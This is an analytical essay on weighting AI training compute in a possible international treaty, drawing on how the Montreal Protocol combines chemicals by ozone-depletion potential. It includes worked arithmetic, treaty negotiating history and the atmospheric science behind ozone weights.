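# Weighting AI computing power by efficiency, capability or risk, on the model of ozone-depletion potentials

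## Why a treaty might weight computing power

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Lawmakers in the European Union, and for a time in the United States, have used it to identify models that deserve extra scrutiny, and most proposals for an international limit on AI would cap either training compute or the chips that supply it. Operations are easier to count than intelligence is to measure. But two developers can each use 10²⁵ operations and end up with models of very different ability, because one has better methods or data. Methods also improve from year to year, so a fixed cap on raw operations allows more capable models over time.

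The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, addresses a similar problem: a tonne of one chemical can do many times the damage of a tonne of another. Each party multiplies its tonnes of each chemical by an agreed number, the chemical's ozone-depletion potential (ODP), and the treaty limits the sum. A chemical's ODP is the ozone loss from a given mass of it divided by the loss from the same mass of the refrigerant CFC-11. An AI treaty could in principle weight computing operations in the same way, by how much capability they yield or how much danger they create.

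### Counting the operations

The total computing power used in a training run is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) distinguishes this total from a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. Its example is the NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week, and multiplying by the number of chips gives the total for a week-long run.

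An outsider who cannot see the chips can work from the model instead. For a dense transformer, the language-model design in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (word fragments). *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the same approximation. The six is the sum of two operations per parameter per token when the model makes its prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more when the training algorithm works backwards through the network to correct the error. Take 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens: 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly 32,000 A100s running flat out for a week. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a real run would need more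 of them or take longer.

It is debatable which operations should count toward the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first long run over a mass of text, partly because later fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. Those figures date from 2024, and the growth of reinforcement learning has probably made them too low. But they also cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's abilities as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A raw count could therefore rise by only about 1% when a model improves as much as it would from several times the original compute.

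### Why the cap loosens

Counting compute makes sense only because of scaling laws, which researchers found by training many models of different sizes. As compute increases, with parameters and data growing in step, a model's error at predicting text (its loss) falls along a smooth curve that is roughly a power law. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes loss as a measure of how well a raw model compresses the information in text, and notes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability, though particular abilities can appear abruptly. Each curve applies to one architecture and one training recipe. A better recipe shifts the whole curve, so reaching the same loss takes less compute.

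The shifts add up quickly. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, report that between 2012 and 2022 better algorithms halved the compute needed for 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, every nine months. Three years at that pace is four halvings. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would by then admit models that would have needed 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the day of signature. (For language models, *GATE* cites an estimate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which compounds to about the same sixteenfold.)

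Heim and Pilz distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect lets more groups reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets those who spend the most achieve more for the same money. Under a FLOP cap, the first would let groups far below the cap reach abilities that the drafters had meant to exclude, and the second would let developers training at the cap exceed those abilities. Cheaper chips would let more people afford to reach the cap but would not change what it permits. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, concludes that a cap on training compute would not pause AI development even if it were set below the amounts in common use, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

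The obvious remedy is to keep lowering the cap. In Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre proposes a hard limit of 10²⁷ FLOP and accepts that algorithmic progress may require lowering it, or may eventually make compute the wrong thing to limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that regulators could adjust the threshold when a model reaches a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than the previous best.

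Giving every operation a weight of two has the same effect as halving the cap for everyone, so weights matter only when developers differ in efficiency. A single cap has to assume a common level of efficiency, which makes it too loose for a laboratory with the best methods and too tight for one with ordinary methods. A weight set for each training run could account for that difference, and this seems to be the main argument for weighting. Such weights would be hard to set, however, because they depend on how efficient each laboratory is, and the more efficient laboratories have every reason to hide that.

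### The weighted sum and three candidate weights

The general formula is short:

weighted total = q₁w₁ + q₂w₂ + … + qₙwₙ

Each q is a physical quantity (tonnes, FLOP) and each w is its weight. Suppose a country carries out one run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP with ordinary methods, at weight 1, and another of 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP with methods five times as efficient, at weight 5. The raw total is 5 × 10²⁵ and the weighted total is 9 × 10²⁵, more than half of it from the smaller run. The weights also act as exchange rates. If the country gave up the efficient run, it could use another 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP with ordinary methods under the same limit.

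Of the candidate weights, an efficiency multiplier most directly addresses the problem of the loosening cap. It is the number of times more compute that a reference method would need to match the result, and multiplying it by the training compute gives effective compute. Like an ODP, it needs a reference with a value of one. *GATE* defines 2025 software as providing one "effective FLOP" per physical FLOP and lets the ratio rise to a ceiling of 100,000. The multiplier also needs a measure of what counts as the same result, such as loss or a benchmark score. A developer can roughly estimate the multiplier in advance from small trial runs, but Heim and Koessler regard such forecasts as unreliable and hold that a proper figure requires an analysis of the finished model's performance.

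Regulators could apply a cruder version before training by assigning a weight to each technique rather than to each run. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) considers model expansion, in which a developer grows a large model out of a smaller one already trained, saving an estimated 20 to 76% of the compute. The paper recommends that such models trigger US duties at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half the 10²⁶ in the former executive order, or, more cautiously, at 2 × 10²⁵. Those thresholds amount to weights of two and five, whereas the estimated savings imply multipliers of 1.25 to about 4.2. A table with one weight for each technique would look much like the ozone treaty's list of chemicals, but it would cover only the techniques that regulators knew about.

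A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Evaluators can compute it after training, or during training from snapshots of the model, but not before training starts. It fits poorly in the formula because a model's score already reflects its training compute, so multiplying FLOP by the score would count that compute twice. The index works better as a weight on the compute that people later use to run the model, or as evidence for setting an efficiency multiplier.

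Risk indicators are meant to reflect potential harm directly, rather than a model's abilities. Some are available before training begins. A developer knows whether it is about to train on biological sequences, for example, and the former US order had a separate threshold for biological models. Other indicators, such as how freely a model can act or how many systems depend on it, emerge only once the model is in use and keep changing after that, whereas the ozone-depletion potential of CFC-11 is the same however the chemical is used.

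Timing is important because a limit that can be applied only after a model exists comes too late to prevent its training. Heim and Koessler rate effective compute and capability evaluations as better guides to risk than raw training compute, but harder to measure and easier to circumvent. In 2024 they advised regulators against using effective compute.

### Who has proposed a weighted unit

The closest AI equivalent to an ODP-tonne is Effective Compute-at-Risk, which Mehta (2026) proposes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* for models that laboratories run internally. Mehta adapts the idea from banks, which multiply each asset by a factor for its riskiness and hold capital in proportion to the sum. A model's score is its effective training compute × autonomy × reach. Autonomy and reach run from zero to one, relative to the most autonomous and the most widely deployed systems in the industry.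 A model with 10²⁶ effective FLOP, autonomy of 0.5 and reach of 0.2 would score 10²⁵. Models with higher scores would undergo more testing and more independent audits. Mehta proposes the measure as a voluntary pilot for national regulators, beginning with the United States, and not as a treaty limit.

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) describes a system in which a regulator would limit the total compute for high-stakes training runs and hand out tradable permits. Independent evaluations would set a multiplier for how many permits each run needs, and developers with stronger safeguards would need fewer. The article gives no formula for the multiplier.

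Other proposals use measures of capability but don't multiply anything by them. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would require companies to devote minimum shares of their compute to outside customers (70%, say) and to published safety research (25%, say). The government would raise or lower those minimums according to an index of capabilities. Kaplan discusses a suggestion by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories adopt common limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements. Such a limit would apply to the result of training rather than the number of operations, though pre-training loss doesn't reflect what a model later learns through reinforcement learning.

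*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) surveyed eight proposals from researchers and campaigners for international AI agreements. Four set numerical thresholds, all in raw FLOP, FLOP per second or numbers of chips. Where proposals do use weights, these correct for differences in hardware but not in algorithms. *Article II*, part of a draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, converts every chip into "H100-equivalents" based on its speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes, which for an H100 is 990 × 16 = 15,840. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies disclose GPU-hours weighted by chip type.

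No government is known to have proposed a treaty unit that weights AI compute by efficiency, capability or risk. The nearest thing in law is probably the EU's power to amend its compute threshold to account for algorithmic improvements.

### Five tests for a weight

A weight for AI compute may not track harm well, because compute is only loosely related to capability, and capability to risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, further removed from it than capability is. Weighting might bring the count closer to capability. But as Heim and Koessler point out, effective compute is only as good a guide as the performance measure it is based on. If that measure is loss, the weighted figure tracks risk no better than the raw one. Risk also depends on attackers and defences, which no property of the training run captures.

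A second test is stability. A treaty needs a number that does not depend much on the size of the run, the choice of benchmark or the year. Mehta's factors would fail this test as treaty weights because they change with the year. They are relative to the industry's frontier, so an unchanged model would score lower as soon as a more autonomous one appeared elsewhere. Mehta counts the moving reference point as an advantage, and it may well be one for a regulator who wants to follow the frontier. But under a fixed international cap, it would let the weighted total fall without any real reduction.

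Weighted amounts of computing power also may not add up the way amounts of a chemical do. Two tonnes of a chemical do about twice the damage of one, but two training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP yield two models of similar ability, not one model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Once a model exists, its owner can also copy it with no further training. Mehta makes a related point about banking, where auditors can check a balance sheet against an accounting identity; no such identity exists for capability.

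A weighted total would be harder to audit than a raw count of computing power, and even the raw count is difficult to verify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the regulatory regimes it surveys has an independent technical means of confirming that reported training compute is accurate. Auditors would also have to check the weight, which may require access to the training methods themselves. Developers that calculated their own weights could also skew them, as banks did when they chose favourable assumptions for their own risk weights. Regulators responded by requiring a bank's own figure to be at least 72.5% of what the standard method gives.

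Last, rivals have to agree on the weights. Any set of weights shifts the burden among the parties, and a country whose laboratories had the best methods would have its compute count for more than its competitors'. Being able to trade one kind of run against another might make a limit easier to accept, since each party could choose where to cut. But there is currently no limit to apply weights to. In September 2026 President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that the United States must stay ahead of China. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the executive who had proposed pacing conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries may not be achievable.

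## Treaty records: how the ozone agreement adds up different chemicals

The Montreal Protocol limits what it calls a party's "calculated levels" of production and consumption, and the method for calculating them takes up less than a page. Under *Article 3*, in the current text from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), each country weights its production for the year by the ODPs in the treaty's annexes and adds up the results separately for each group of chemicals. It does the same for imports and exports, and its consumption is production plus imports minus exports. (For HFCs, which the Kigali Amendment added in 2016, the weights are global warming potentials instead.)

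Suppose a country makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12, at a weight of 1.0, and 500 tonnes of CFC-113, at 0.8. Its production level is 1,000 + 400 = 1,400 ODP-tonnes. If it also imports 200 tonnes of CFC-11, at 1.0, and exports 300 tonnes of CFC-113, its consumption is 1,400 + 200 − 240 = 1,360 ODP-tonnes. Since 1993, parties have not been able to subtract exports to countries outside the treaty, so consumption would be 1,600 ODP-tonnes if the CFC-113 went to such a country.

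The weights apply only to what the treaty counts as production. Article 1 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* excludes chemicals that are recycled, destroyed by an approved technology, or used entirely to make other chemicals. It also excludes chemicals already in a finished product, such as the coolant in a refrigerator.

Article 3 makes each party responsible for determining its own levels, but in practice parties report metric tonnes and the treaty's Secretariat does the weighting. The Secretariat can do this because Article 7, as the parties rewrote it in *Annex III: The Copenhagen Amendment* (1992), requires separate figures for each chemical. The United States had originally wanted parties to disclose less. In a letter that UNEP (1987) circulated in February of that year, it proposed that each government report "just four figures": total production,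 imports, exports and amounts destroyed. Its draft treaty would also have kept everything but the final weighted total confidential. The Secretariat would then have had to trust each government's weighting, and could not have recalculated old totals if a weight changed.

### What can be swapped for what

Annex A has two groups, which together contain the first eight chemicals the treaty controlled. The weights below are from the annexes to *The Montreal Protocol*, and the last column shows 100 divided by the weight.

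| Group | Chemical | ODP | Tonnes that make 100 ODP-tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | CFC-11 | 1.0 | 100 |
| I | CFC-12 | 1.0 | 100 |
| I | CFC-113 | 0.8 | 125 |
| I | CFC-114 | 1.0 | 100 |
| I | CFC-115 | 0.6 | 167 |
| II | Halon-1211 | 3.0 | 33 |
| II | Halon-1301 | 10.0 | 10 |
| II | Halon-2402 | 6.0 | 17 |

Within a group, a party can cut whichever chemical it likes. If it gives up 100 tonnes of CFC-12, it can make 125 tonnes of CFC-113, because 125 × 0.8 = 100. It needs no permission for this, and its calculated level does not change. By the same arithmetic, 100 tonnes of CFC-12 would equal 10 tonnes of halon-1301, but the treaty does not allow that exchange. Article 2A limits the CFCs and Article 2B limits the halons, so cutting one group does not raise the limit on the other.

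The treaty gives no reason for limiting CFCs and halons separately, but the negotiating record suggests some. US rules that mirrored the original deal would have halved CFC production by 1998 but only frozen halons at their 1986 level, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. With one pooled limit, halon users could have exceeded their freeze by funding CFC cuts elsewhere, or CFC users could have avoided some of their cuts by giving up a small amount of halon. Robert Reinstein, a US trade official who negotiated the control article, recalled in an oral history from the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST) that halons were used to put out fires, particularly in aircraft cockpits, and that both the Soviet Union and the United States wanted to keep them for military use.

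The halon weights were also the least certain. Scientists at the April 1987 talks called them provisional, according to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987), and noted that the damage halons do depends on how much chlorine is already in the stratosphere. Halon-2402 still had no weight after the treaty was signed. A Finnish government bill from 1988, on the legal database Edilex, gives its ODP as "to be determined". On the April group's rough figures for 1985, halons made up about 2% of the combined tonnage of CFCs and halons but about 12% of the weighted total. If the two had been in a common pool, an error in the halon weights would have changed how many tonnes of CFC a country could make by giving up halons.

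Separate limits later made it easy to phase out the groups at different speeds. The amended treaty required industrialised countries to cut their production and consumption of halons to zero in 1994, but that year it still allowed them to produce and consume CFCs at 25% of their 1986 levels.

Most of the limits are percentages of a party's own past level, so only the ratios between weights in the same group affect what a party may do. If the treaty doubled all three halon weights, each party's baseline and current total would both double, and the required cuts would stay the same. Where a group contains a single chemical, such as methyl bromide, the weight cancels out. The absolute size of the weights would matter under a fixed cap on AI compute, but drafters could avoid arguing about it by setting limits as percentages of each country's own base year. A country with high compute in its base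 year would still keep its advantage.

The limits on HCFCs, the milder chemicals that industry adopted as substitutes for CFCs, are an exception, because the weight of HCFCs relative to CFCs affects how many tonnes of HCFCs a country can consume. The Copenhagen Amendment capped a country's HCFC consumption at its 1989 level plus 3.1% of its 1989 CFC consumption, both in ODP-tonnes. A country that consumed 10,000 ODP-tonnes of CFCs and 200 of HCFCs in 1989 would get a cap of 510 ODP-tonnes. If it used only HCFC-22, whose weight is 0.055, it could consume about 9,300 tonnes. The cap is based on 1989 consumption, so cutting CFCs faster afterwards did not increase it.

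### When a weight is uncertain

Some entries in Annex C, which covers HCFCs and a family of bromine compounds, stand for several isomers, molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements. Isomers can differ greatly in how much damage they do, so the annex gives a range for these entries. Under a footnote in the annex, the highest value in the range counts. HCFC-235, for example, has nine isomers and a range of 0.03 to 0.52, so a hundred tonnes of it counts as 52 ODP-tonnes, even if it consists of an isomer whose own value would give 3.

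According to the same footnote, the single values are calculated from laboratory measurements, while the ranges are estimates and less certain. The most commercially viable isomers have their own entries with single values. The HCFC-123 family has a range of 0.02 to 0.06, but the isomer that industry mainly uses has a value of 0.02. So a company with a marketable chemical had some reason to get it measured and listed separately.

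The upper end of a range is not always a true maximum, though. The range for the HCFC-141 family is 0.005 to 0.07, and the upper figure is meant to be the estimate for the most damaging isomer, but the annex lists one isomer, HCFC-141b, at 0.11.

An AI treaty could adopt the same rule for efficiency multipliers, counting a training run at the top of its estimated range until the developer supplied better evidence. This would put the burden of uncertainty on the developer, who is best placed to reduce it. The rule would be harsher than in Annex C if the techniques that everyone uses had wide ranges, because there the commercially important HCFCs mostly had single values and the widest ranges belonged to chemicals that few people made.

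### Moving production between countries

Article 2 also lets a party transfer any portion of its calculated level of production to another party, provided that their combined production in each group stays within their combined limit. Both must notify the Secretariat of the terms and the period. The treaty calls this "industrial rationalization", which Article 1 defines as a transfer made for economic efficiency or to cope with expected shortages when plants close. The first stage of the CFC controls also let a country's production rise up to 10% above its 1986 level for rationalization and to supply developing countries.

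The idea came out of a dispute over what to limit. In Reinstein's account, the Europeans wanted to control only production, while the United States wanted to control consumption. Europe exported about 40% of what it made, so under a production limit it could have supplied its own users by exporting less, leaving importing countries short. Reinstein says he and a friend at the European Commission worked out a compromise over dinner that would limit both. Neither had authority to propose it, so they got a Swedish delegate to do so. UNEP's report of the April session broadly fits this account, since it describes a revised formula drawing on proposals from Sweden and the European Community.

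Limiting every country's production created a problem because chemical plants do not run economically at low output. Reinstein put the minimum economical output at about 70% of capacity. Suppose three countries each have one plant that can make 100 ODP-tonnes a year, and each country has to cut production to 60. Without transfers, all three plants run below the minimum. If one country closes its plant and transfers 30 ODP-tonnes of its allowance to each of the others, the two remaining plants run at 90% of capacity and total output is still 180 ODP-tonnes.

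Reinstein says that some people call this an early form of emissions trading, but sees it as only a way of managing plant capacity. That may have been its purpose, but the rule allows more. Countries transfer an amount of calculated production within a group of chemicals, so a country that gave up 100 tonnes of CFC-12 could let its partner make 125 tonnes of CFC-113. The treaty is stricter about consumption. Members of a regional bloc such as the European Union can meet their consumption limits jointly, but otherwise countries can transfer only HCFC consumption, and only from an industrialised country whose CFC use in 1989 was no more than 0.25 kilograms a head. A country could therefore move production abroad or take it on much more easily than it could buy the right to use more of the chemicals at home.

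### Who wanted a weighted group

The United States had proposed the basic formula by November 1986. UNEP's *Revised Draft Protocol on Chlorofluorocarbons* (1986), a US text, would have required each party to multiply the amount of each chemical by its "ozone depletion weight" and add the products. The list of chemicals was to cover all fully halogenated alkanes, the class that includes CFCs and halons. Canada agreed that controls should be based on each chemical's power to deplete ozone, but disagreed with the United States on how to divide the total.

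Others wanted a shorter list of chemicals. At the first round of talks in December 1986, the European Community proposed starting with a production limit on CFC-11 and CFC-12, according to UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986). The delegates also split about evenly over whether they had a mandate to discuss anything beyond CFCs. In February 1987 Japan took a similar position to the Community's, favouring immediate rules for those two chemicals and a scientific review before adding others. According to UNEP's report of the February session (1987), delegates had weighted figures in which CFC-12 accounted for 33.6% of the depletion, CFC-11 for 31.6%, CFC-113 for 10.1% and each of the two main halons for 8.4%.

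In April the United States again asked for a freeze on all these chemicals, including halons, "weighted collectively". The scientists at the session supported controlling them as a group, because users of CFC-11 and CFC-12 might otherwise switch to CFC-114 or CFC-115, which are about as harmful and last a long time in the atmosphere. This is a good argument for covering many chemicals, but it does not require a weighted sum, because a separate cap on each chemical would also have stopped the switching. The weighted sum also let each country choose which chemicals to cut.

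By the end of that session, UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, reported general agreement to freeze CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-113, and a decision to treat the chemicals "in combination". Halons remained unsettled, and the European Community cautioned that its offers covered only CFC-11 and CFC-12. UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987), from July, still added up all the controlled substances in one total. It also included a separate freeze on halons, in square brackets because it was not agreed. The words "for each group of substances" appear in the original *Article 3*, signed in September. The split into groups therefore seems to have been added in the last two months, and the United States got its weighted sum but not the single pool it had asked for.

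It is harder to establish whether the weighting won over Japan. CFC-113 was mainly a solvent for cleaning electronics, and Japan had a large electronics industry to protect. A weighted group would have helped such a country. Suppose a country used 80,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1986 and 50,000 tonnes of CFC-113, or 120,000 ODP-tonnes in all. A 50% cut would leave it 60,000 ODP-tonnes. It could keep using all of its CFC-113, which counts as 40,000 ODP-tonnes, if it reduced the other two from 80,000 tonnes to 20,000.

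But Japan's statements in the February and April reports mention neither CFC-113 nor the weighting. In April its delegate raised scientific uncertainty, the cost of controls and access to information about substitutes. Japan eventually accepted the limit. In *Greenhouse effect*, a UK Parliament record from late 1988, an MP asks whether Britain has pressed Japan to accept limits on CFC-113, and the minister replies that it has not and that Japan has already ratified. The flexibility of a group limit may well be part of the reason Japan accepted, but this is an inference from the arithmetic, so it would be risky to cite Japan as proof that weights can bring a reluctant state into an AI agreement.

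## Atmospheric studies: how ozone weights were estimated and why the treaty kept old values

The Montreal Protocol gives CFC-113 an ODP of 0.8, which matches the results of atmospheric computer models from the spring of 1987. Six scientific assessments between 1991 and 2014 rated a tonne of CFC-113 as at least as damaging to ozone as a tonne of CFC-12, but the parties never changed the number.

### What goes into an ODP

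Donald Wuebbles, an American atmospheric scientist, proposed the ozone-depletion potential (ODP) in 1983. It is the ratio of the ozone loss caused by a chemical to the loss caused by CFC-11. In *Ozone Depletion and Chlorine Loading Potentials*, a chapter of the 1991 international ozone assessment, Pyle, Solomon and colleagues count each loss over the whole time the gas stays in the atmosphere. To calculate the losses, a modeller adds a steady emission of the chemical to a simulated atmosphere, waits until ozone settles at a new level, and then does the same with CFC-11.

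A short formula can replace most of the modelling. Burkholder, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2022), in *Summary of Abundances, Lifetimes, ODPs, REs, GWPs, and GTPs*, give this version for chemicals that contain chlorine:

ODP = (n ÷ 3) × (M₁₁ ÷ M) × (τ ÷ τ₁₁) × (f ÷ f₁₁)

Here n is the number of chlorine atoms in a molecule (CFC-11 has three), M is the molecular mass, τ is the lifetime in the atmosphere, and f is the fraction of the gas that has broken down and released its chlorine in the stratosphere, where the ozone layer is. The subscript 11 marks the values for CFC-11. The first two factors compare how much chlorine a kilogram of each gas contains, the third compares how long the gases last, and the fourth compares how readily they release their chlorine in the stratosphere.

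CFC-113 and CFC-11 both have three chlorine atoms per molecule, so the first factor for CFC-113 is 1. Its molecules are heavier, which gives a second factor of 137.5 ÷ 187.5 = 0.73. In the 1991 assessment's figures, it lasts 110 years against 55 for CFC-11, a factor of 2, and releases about 75% as much of its chlorine. The product is 1.1, close to the assessment's final value of 1.07. HCFC-22 has a much lower value, 0.055, mainly because most of it breaks down near the ground within about 16 years and never reaches the stratosphere.

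For chemicals containing bromine, the ODP calculation also includes a factor for how much more ozone a bromine atom destroys than a chlorine atom. Model estimates of this factor in the 1991 assessment ranged from about 10 to 80. The assessment adopted 40, based on measurements in the polar stratosphere, and Burkholder and colleagues use 60. Bromine destroys ozone partly by reacting with chlorine compounds, so a halon's ODP changes with the amount of chlorine in the stratosphere.

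A single ozone-depletion value works only for gases that last long enough to mix evenly through the lower atmosphere. The damage from short-lived chemicals, such as the solvent dichloromethane, depends on where and in what season they escape. The treaty does not control dichloromethane, so its drafters never had to choose a value for it.

### The Würzburg comparison

At the February 1987 round of treaty talks, the United States circulated an analysis of how different controls would affect the ozone layer. The analysis used a single simplified model, and no other group had run the same scenarios, so delegates could not tell how far to trust the results. UNEP therefore called a meeting of modellers in Würzburg, West Germany, on 9 and 10 April, less than three weeks before the next round.

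UNEP's *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments of Ozone Layer* (1987) names seven experts. Four came from the United States (Ko, Sze, Watson and Wuebbles himself), and the others were Brasseur from Belgium, Isaksen from Norway and Jenkins from Britain. They had five models:

| Model | Type | Included bromine |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (Connell) | Simplified one-dimensional | Yes |
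| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (Wuebbles) | One-dimensional | Yes |
| Atmospheric and Environmental Research, a US company (Sze) | One-dimensional | Yes |
| Belgian Institute of Space Aeronomy (Brasseur) | One-dimensional | No |
| University of Oslo (Isaksen) | Two-dimensional | No |

A one-dimensional model treats the atmosphere as a single vertical column, and a two-dimensional one adds latitude. The simplified Livermore model was used for all nine scenarios, and the group compared the five models on four of them. In one, countries froze CFC-11 and CFC-12 at 1986 levels, with 80% compliance in the industrialised world. The models predicted global ozone losses of 1.7% to 3.3% by 2020 and 6.1% to 10.2% by 2050. Across the four scenarios, the forecasts agreed to within a factor of two. The Oslo model gave the largest losses, and the simplified model gave somewhat smaller ones than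 the conventional one-dimensional models, so if the American analysis was wrong, it had more likely understated the danger than exaggerated it.

The modellers did not claim that agreement among the five models made the forecasts accurate. The models handled chemistry and sunlight in similar ways, so a mistake in that shared science would have caused errors in all five, and nobody had properly tested any of them against the real atmosphere. The modellers also thought the choice of scenario mattered more than the choice of model, especially the assumption about how fast CFC use would grow in developing countries.

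The same report has a table of ODPs from two of the models. The company's model gave CFC-113 a value of 0.84 and Livermore's gave 0.78. For halon-1301 the figures were 8 and 11.4. The treaty that governments signed five months later lists 0.8 for CFC-113 and 10 for halon-1301.

### Why a ratio is safer than a forecast

For the freeze scenario, the highest forecast for 2050 was 67% above the lowest, while the two estimates for CFC-113 differed by only 8%. Two models are bound to show less spread than five, but an ODP should also vary less between models because it is a ratio of two results from the same model. If a model makes ozone half as sensitive to chlorine as it really is, both results are half what they should be, and the error cancels.

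Errors that affect the two chemicals in a ratio differently do not cancel. The Würzburg values for halon-1301 were 43% apart, and those for HCFC-22 (0.05 and 0.08) were 60% apart. Halons depend on bromine chemistry, which does not affect CFC-11 in the same way, and HCFC-22 depends on how fast the lower atmosphere destroys it. Pyle and colleagues also judged that models compare similar chemicals better than they compare a CFC with an HCFC. Ratios between the treaty's groups are the least reliable, which is a scientific argument for keeping the groups separate, whatever reasons the drafters had. An efficiency multiplier for AI is also a ratio, and its errors would cancel only if they affected the reference method and the new method in the same way.

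Two models can agree and both be wrong, even when comparing similar chemicals. The Würzburg table lists lifetimes of 65 years for CFC-11 and 90 for CFC-113. By 1991 the best estimates were 55 and 110, which raised the ratio of CFC-113's lifetime to CFC-11's from 1.4 to 2. This change probably explains most of the rise in CFC-113's ODP from about 0.8 to 1.07.

### Measured air and shorter horizons

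By 1991 scientists could estimate ODPs with less reliance on models. In early 1989, research aircraft had collected air from the Arctic stratosphere at heights of 15 to 21 kilometres. From the amount of each gas that remained, scientists could work out how much had broken down, and so base f in the formula on measurements. ODPs calculated this way are called semi-empirical. Scientists assumed that chlorine and bromine caused all the observed ozone loss, which was well supported near the poles and likely at middle latitudes.

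The models of the time were least accurate below 25 kilometres, where much of the ozone loss was happening, partly on the surfaces of polar cloud particles. They reproduced neither these clouds nor the movement of air there very well, and they underestimated how much chlorine was released by gases that break down slowly. Their ODPs for HCFC-22 were 0.032 to 0.048, below the semi-empirical range of 0.05 to 0.08.

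The measurements needed interpretation too. HCFC-22 was increasing by 7 to 10% a year, so the estimate of how much had broken down depended on when the air had left the lower atmosphere. The ODP was 0.058 if the air had left three years before, when it contained less HCFC-22, and 0.084 if there was no delay. The assessment chose 0.055 and gave a better than 90% chance that the true value was below 0.11. It warned that even this range was probably too narrow, since it left out processes that nobody could yet quantify. By 2014 the estimate had fallen to 0.034, back within the range of the old models.

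A gas's ODP also depends on the period over which damage is counted. The usual ODP covers the whole life of each gas, but HCFC-22 does most of its damage within two decades, while CFC-11 takes many decades. The 1991 chapter gives a formula for shorter periods, which ignores the time gases take to reach the stratosphere. Using the chapter's lifetimes, the formula shows that a tonne of HCFC-22 has done about 47% of its eventual damage after ten years, compared with only 17% for a tonne of CFC-11. The ten-year ODP of HCFC-22 is 0.055 × 47 ÷ 17, or about 0.15, nearly three times the usual value.

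Pyle and colleagues found that HCFCs and many halons would do considerably more harm over the following decade than their steady-state ODPs implied, in some cases two to five times as much. For HCFCs over very short periods, the factor could reach ten. A government had reason to use the higher short-term values if it was worried about the ozone layer in the 1990s, and the lower steady-state values if it was worried about the next century. The treaty uses the steady-state values, which make HCFCs look relatively harmless.

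### The treaty's values and later ones

The fact sheet *Ozone Depleting Potential (ODP) of Refrigerants* lists the treaty's values beside those of five later assessments. It comes from OzonAction, the UNEP branch that helps countries comply with the treaty. The table below adds the 1991 estimates from Pyle and colleagues. Their estimate for methyl bromide, a pesticide, is a semi-empirical range.

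| Chemical | Treaty | 1991 | 1998 | 2002 | 2006 | 2010 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| CFC-113 | 0.8 | 1.07 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.20 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Halon-1301 | 10 | 16 | 13 | 12 | 16 | 15.9 | 15.2 |
| Methyl bromide | 0.6 | 0.44–0.69 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.66 | – |

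Daniel, Reimann and colleagues report in *Scenarios and Information for Policymakers* that the values in the 2022 assessment were almost identical to those of 2018. Only the Executive Summary of the 2026 assessment is out, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, a web page of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). NOAA's timetable gives 31 December for the full assessment. Research on the weights continues even for chemicals that hardly anyone makes any more. In April 2026, Tuffnell, Leedham-Elvidge and colleagues published improved estimates for four long-lived CFCs, including CFC-114 and CFC-115, in *Observationally-derived Fractional Release Factors, Ozone Depletion Potentials, and Stratospheric Lifetimes*.

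Carbon tetrachloride's treaty value, about 50% above the 2014 estimate, may be the most obvious error in the table. It changes no country's duties, because carbon tetrachloride is the only substance in its group. An error in the ratio between CFC-12 and CFC-113 matters more because those two share a group.

The treaty's weights treat 100 tonnes of CFC-12 as equal to 125 tonnes of CFC-113, so a country can swap one for the other. Under the 2014 values, that swap removes 100 × 0.73 = 73 units of depletion and adds 125 × 0.81 = 101, which raises the estimated damage by about 39%. To keep the swap neutral under those values, the country could make only about 90 tonnes of CFC-113.

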